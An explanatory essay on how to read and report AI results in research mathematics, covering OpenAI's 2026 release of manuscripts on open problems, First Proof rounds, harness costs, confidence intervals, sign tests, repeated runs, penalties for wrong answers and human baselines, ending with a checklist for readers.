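Nie and colleagues argue that models are better at judging answers than at producing them, and that the gap widens as models improve. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, o3 answered about 20% correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. These figures don't support the claim, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts, and rejecting every answer would do better still on questions this hard. The counts above are better evidence that o3 had some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, since with the simple prompt it passed 78% of the correct answers and about 45% of the wrong ones.

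Judging is easier mostly when the answer contains something that can be tested without redoing the work. The red-and-blue colouring is an extreme case, since even a beginner could write a program to check it. Someone looking for a half-remembered book will often recognise the right title immediately, but a model that has only the question can't. A historical claim with a precise citation is easy to check for anyone who can find the source, but very hard for a judge without web access.

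Proofs are less clear-cut. Following an argument usually takes less time than finding one, but one misquoted theorem can hide the whole difficulty, as it did in First Proof's heat-flow problem. Current models are much stronger than o3, so they would surely screen UQ's answers better, but they also write more convincing wrong answers. It's unclear from the 2025 results which effect is larger.

### Announcements as evidence

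Much of the public evidence about AI and open problems comes from company announcements. In one, an October 2025 post credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems when it had only found published solutions. SiliconANGLE reports that Thomas Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. It also reports that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, deleted his post. Finding these solutions is useful to mathematicians, but it shows skill at searching the literature rather than at solving open problems.

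In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao identified four weaknesses in evidence from announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom adopt his list and add a fifth, the lack of comparison between models. The list is useful for assessing a much larger announcement, OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The table draws on OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the analysis by Leech and colleagues, and Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

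| Weakness | What readers need to know | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | How often the model failed | It attempted about 4,000 problems |
| Costs | How many attempts and how much computing it took | The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Human scaffolding | How far people guided the work | Most results came from one prompt to one agent, but it published the prompts for only ten |
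| Contamination | How much of each solution was already in the literature | The papers cite earlier work, and it promised better citations in future |
| No comparison across models | Whether other models could do the same | Results from one unreleased model |

OpenAI disclosed far more in this case than in October 2025. The number of attempts is especially valuable because it lets readers calculate a success rate. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. The success rate is therefore 9% if every result counts and 6% if only full solutions count. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty.

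The three-hour figure covers only the successful attempts. If each failed attempt also used three hours, the 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours, or 51 hours for each full solution. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of this computing costs between $100 and $1,000, so a full solution would cost $1,700 to $17,000. Adamczewski and Bloom's estimate for their benchmark, about $10,000 for each solution, falls within that range. The real figure for OpenAI's release is probably higher, because failures tend to use more computing than successes. On FrontierMath Erdős, all 66 of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts used their entire budget.

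One of the most important results was that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI said it hadn't used its standard procedure for this proof, so the three-hour average and the single prompt may not describe how the model found it.

Tao's list doesn't include whether the solutions are correct. About 156 of the results came with complete Lean proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after releasing them.

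Three withdrawals are few for a release of this size, but people found those errors almost immediately, so three is only a minimum for the number of flawed papers. Some of the papers also rely on each other. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new results from the release. An error in either could invalidate it.

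The release also helps answer an old doubt that AI might be unusually good at the kind of problem that benchmarks built on the generator–verifier gap can include. In July 2026, Dan Romik, another member of Epoch AI's editorial board, predicted that for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. Three months later, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, and the proof about the zeta function was 199 pages.

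The Riemann hypothesis says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Romik had used it as an example of a question the benchmark can't include, because a verifier could check a counterexample but not a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

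## Running the test and reporting the score

Two groups can give the same model the same questions, grade the answers equally well and still report very different scores because one allowed more time, more attempts or a better harness. There is no settled standard for these choices yet. NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves problems specific to testing AI agents, such as harness design, to other guidance.

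### What to settle before the run

| Condition | Decide before the run | Publish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort | The same |
| Harness | Code and prompts | Code and prompts |
| Tools | Web search, programming, Lean | What the system looked up and ran |
| Limits | Hours, tokens or dollars | Time and cost for each problem, including failures |
| Attempts | How many, and who or what picks the answer | Every submitted answer |
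| Human involvement | None, or exactly what people may do | Every message from a person |
| Technical faults | When a crashed run may start again | Crashes, refusals and wrong answers, counted separately |

For the June round of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues required every system to log all the tokens it read and wrote. For October, First Proof also lists the effort settings. GPT-6 Astra ran at maximum effort and the model behind Anthropic's Siege only at high effort, so comparing the two systems partly means comparing their settings.

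Evaluators need to set time limits in advance because extra time on failed problems can only raise a score. A language model judged that UCLA's Ansatz harness solved eight of the ten June problems within its original limit. The team then let it continue on the other two, and it solved one more. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also discloses that an operator had the harness get strategic advice from a model before resuming one of the June problems.

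Even a small hint can matter, since choosing a strategy is often the hard part of a proof. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that its work on First Proof's first batch involved "limited human supervision". OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.

"One attempt" can also mean several things. First Proof allows one submission per problem, but in June it set no limit on the tokens a system could use to produce it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search that writes 128 proofs in its first round, checks each 64 times, and continues for up to eight rounds. The search may therefore choose its one submission from 1,024 proofs. This is a legitimate way to solve a problem, but the result is weak evidence of how often the model is right when it answers once.

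Evaluators need the raw logs to find faults that don't show in the final score. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which three models were supposed to check a proof. Two found real errors. The call to the third failed, and the software recorded the failure as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. This proof was wrong anyway, but the same fault could cause a correct proof to be rejected.

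### What the harness adds, and what it costs

In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems for $36, with one query per problem. The ProofCouncil harness, which mainly uses the same model, solved 9 for $1,888, according to First Proof. That is about $5 per solved problem without the harness and $210 with it, and the two additional solutions cost more than $900 each. ProofCouncil also cost far more in June, at about $3,200 compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

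Whether the harness is worth the money depends on what the score is for. A mathematician who needs a proof may find $1,888 cheap, since it would pay for less than four days of a specialist's time at $500 a day. Someone comparing models shouldn't credit GPT-6 Astra with solving nine problems.

The comparison doesn't show that ProofCouncil solved the two extra problems because of its design. ProofCouncil also calls a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, two Claude models and a Gemini model. It cost 52 times as much, and nobody tested what GPT-6 Astra would achieve with 52 attempts at each problem and a simple rule for choosing among them. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved nothing, so spending alone isn't enough.

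A cost figure should include failed attempts, as in *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes a tool for translating mathematics into Lean. The paper gave each model one attempt per lemma, with a limit of 80 turns and 30 minutes, and found that the cost per solved lemma varied more than tenfold between models of similar accuracy.

Cost records are often incomplete, even when a team means to report them. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) tried a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, on every theorem and passed its failures to Claude Opus 5.5. The two models proved 1,325 theorems for a recorded $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone. But 348 of Luna's 2,198 sessions left no usage record, so the true saving was somewhat smaller. The combined run was also slower, with a median of 32 minutes per proof instead of 3, although some of that time was spent recovering from technical problems.

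### How little ten problems can show

If a system solves 9 of 10 problems, its long-run success rate on similar problems could be well below 90%. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. The textbook method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works badly with so few problems. For 9 of 10 it gives a range of 71% to 109%, which includes impossible rates, and for 0 of 10 it gives exactly 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance of success. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites a position paper by Bowyer and colleagues that advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

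The Wilson interval behaves better. It includes every true rate *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For example, if the true rate is 60%, the standard error with ten problems is 15.5 points, and 1.96 times that is 30.4 points. An observed score of 90% is 30 points above that rate, so 60% is just inside the 95% interval.

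| System, October round | Solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| MerLean | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Siege | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Humanize | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

So Humanize may be able to solve one such problem in four. Even with 100 problems, a score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve any. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tested six models on 100 theorems in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, and a model that proved none of them had a confidence interval reaching 3.7%. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points either way takes about 380 problems, far more than anyone could get refereed.

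These intervals assume that the problems are a random sample from a larger collection. First Proof's organisers chose theirs for balance, so the intervals apply at best to hypothetical problems they would have chosen in the same way. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* instead samples conjectures at random from recent papers, so an interval applies to a definite collection, though random conjectures may be less interesting than hand-picked ones.

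### Comparing systems problem by problem

The intervals for ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra overlap a great deal, but overlap is a poor test of whether one system is better, because both attempted the same problems and an easy set would have raised both scores. Comparing their results on each problem removes much of that shared luck.

| | GPT-6 Astra solved it | GPT-6 Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
| **ProofCouncil solved it** | 6 | 3 |
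| **ProofCouncil failed** | 1 | 0 |

The six problems that both systems solved don't help decide between them. Of the other four, ProofCouncil won three and GPT-6 Astra won one ("geodesic boundaries"). If the systems were equally good, each of these four would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 3–1 would happen 10 times in 16, or 63% of the time. The October results are therefore very weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better at such problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. They are much stronger evidence that it beats Humanize, because a 9–0 split would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. Under this calculation, called a sign test, a system needs at least six wins, even with no losses, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

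Comparing problem by problem is more useful on longer tests. Suppose one system solves 68 of 100 questions and another solves 60. The totals are the same in both of these invented cases:

| | Only the better system solved it | Only the worse system solved it | Difference, with 95% margin | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar systems | 10 | 2 | 8 ± 7 points | 4% |
| Very different systems | 24 | 16 | 8 ± 12 points | 27% |

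In the first case, the eight-point lead is probably real. In the second, it could easily be luck, because the systems often succeed on different questions and another selection of questions might reverse their order. Someone who sees only the two totals can't tell which case applies. A report should therefore include each system's result on each question, which takes no extra work and doesn't reveal private questions. The Coq study calculated a separate interval for each model, although all six attempted the same 100 theorems, and it states that it did not test whether one model was better than another.

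### Running the test more than once

A model usually gives a different answer each time, so some of its score is luck on the day. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from the luck of which questions the testers happened to choose. Let *V* be the variance, from one problem to another, in a system's chance of success. Let *W* be the average variance of its result when it repeats a single problem. With *n* problems and *r* runs, the variance of its average score is

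*V*/*n* + *W*/(*nr*).

More runs shrink only the part containing *W*. More problems shrink both.

Repeating a test reduces the standard error only if the system's results vary between runs. For example, two hypothetical systems each solve 7 of 10 problems on average. System A solves the same seven every time and never solves the other three. System B always solves four and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other six. After one run, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points for both. After ten runs, it falls to 8.7 points for B but stays at 14.5 for A, because repeating A's test adds no information. On any single run, B has an 11% chance of scoring 9 or 10 and an 11% chance of scoring 5 or less.

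One run can't show whether a system solves a problem reliably or only some of the time, and GPT-6 Astra has done both. In Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts at Erdős problems, it solved problem 74 in all six runs but problem 548 in only one of three.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, random variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In that case, repeating the run is the cheapest way to get a clearer comparison. But the finding comes from benchmarks with hundreds of questions, so it may not hold for ten research problems that differ widely in difficulty.

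Repeated runs also make it easy to understate the standard error. Ten runs on ten problems give 100 results, and treating them as 100 independent questions would give a standard error of 4.6 points for both A and B. The true figure is about twice as large for A and three times as large for B. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. For related results, the paper resamples whole questions, so that all the results for a question stay together. NIST has proposed a more elaborate method, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the accuracy of each model, and demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Ten problems and five systems would give such a method very little data.

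The main limit on repeating a test is the cost of grading. Ten runs of GPT-6 Astra would have cost $360, but refereeing the resulting 100 proofs at the June rate of about $750 each would have cost $75,000. When a program or Lean can grade the answers, grading costs don't justify reporting only one run.

### Declining to answer

Most tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer, so a system loses nothing by guessing. But a mathematician who receives a wrong proof may spend days checking it. In October, First Proof introduced negative marks to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong answer.

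Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the chance of being right is *c*, answering earns *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) points on average. This is positive only when

*c* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1, a system should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *k* = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with *k* = 0 the system should always answer.

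The next table shows the October results under different penalties. Only Siege declined any problems. Every solution below First Proof's pass mark counts as wrong here, although First Proof's own scores distinguish more levels of quality.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1/4 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8.75 | 8 | 4 |
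| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 6.25 | 4 | −8 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | −2 | −26 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | −7 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −10 | −50 |

ProofCouncil comes first at every penalty in the table. Siege overtakes MerLean once *k* exceeds 1/4 and overtakes GPT-6 Astra once *k* exceeds 4. At *k* = 1, MerLean scores lower than a system that declines every problem. Because the ranking depends on *k*, testers have to announce the penalty before the run, so that they can't choose a convenient one afterwards and developers can adjust their systems to it. GPT-6 Astra might well have declined some problems if a wrong answer had lost it five points, so the last column doesn't predict how systems would score if they were tested under that penalty.

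It is hard to say whether Siege declined the right problems. If it had a 30% chance of solving each of the five, it would have lost two points on average by answering them all at *k* = 1. If its chance was 60%, the same as its success rate on the problems it did answer, it would have gained one point on average. Other systems solved all five, so they weren't impossible. Testers could find out by having a system write its best attempt even when it declines, and grading that attempt separately. But grading five such solutions would take about seven and a half working days at the June pace, and declining is supposed to save the referees that time.

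For a system that can decline to answer, a good report gives both the share of problems it answered and the share of those answers that were right. Siege answered 50% of the problems and got 60% of those right. GPT-6 Astra answered all of them and got 70% right, so there is no sign in this small sample that declining problems made Siege's answers more trustworthy than GPT-6 Astra's.

### Comparing with people

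Nature's report on the June round concluded that the AI systems had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. In one sense this was true by design, because a problem could enter the test only if its authors had solved it, which fixed the human score at 100% in advance.

That 100% is the combined score of ten separate groups, each working in its own field on a problem it had chosen. The groups took from several days to several months, whereas each AI system had 24 hours for all ten problems. The group that solved the heat-flow problem noted that the solution had required "the right mix of people", because some of them knew how to prove uniqueness and others knew the necessary estimates. Probably no single mathematician could have solved more than two or three of the ten in a day.

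Suppose instead that testers give each problem to three specialists who haven't seen it, and that each has an independent 30% chance of solving it in a week. The average specialist then scores 30%, but at least one of the three solves a problem 66% of the time. Either figure, or the authors' 100%, could be called "human performance", and an AI system that scores 50% exceeds only the 30% figure.

These figures are all valid, but they measure different things. The average specialist is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to ask a colleague or a machine. The best of several specialists is closer to what a field can achieve when its members work seriously on a problem. The authors' success shows only that the problem can be solved. A fair report therefore describes who the people were, how they were chosen, how long they had, what they could consult and how many attempted each question.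 It should label the result "specialists working in their own fields" rather than "a human expert", because no single person could have earned that score across ten fields.

GPQA measured roughly how well the average specialist performs, using experts who had not written the questions. Nobody seems to have done the same for research-level proofs, and cost is an obvious reason. At $500 a day, having three specialists work for a week on each of ten problems would cost $75,000, about 40 times as much as ProofCouncil's October run. Until somebody pays for that, the problem authors' own estimates of time and difficulty are the best substitute, though they are rough.

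### A checklist for readers

Few published scores come with everything a reader would want to know. The questions below are in order of importance, from those whose answers can make a score worthless to those that mostly affect what it can be compared with.

1. Does the score count every problem the system attempted? Announced successes without the failures, the first weakness on Tao's list, don't give a success rate.
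2. Could the model, its developer or a search engine have reached the answers?
3. Who decided that the answers were right, and how often are they wrong? A judge model's verdicts need an expert-graded sample, and a faulty answer key limits how high an honest score can go.
4. What exactly ran? If the report names a model but not its harness, effort setting and tools, the score may belong mostly to the harness.
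5. How many attempts lie behind each answer, and did a person choose among them or give hints?
6. Is the lead larger than luck would explain? On ten problems, a lead of two isn't. On a longer test, look for results question by question and for repeated runs.
7. What did the run cost, with failures included, and did every system have the same limits?
8. If the report mentions human performance, which people does it mean, and how much time did they have?
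9. Can an outsider read the answers, the verdicts and the logs? If so, somebody can check the other eight.
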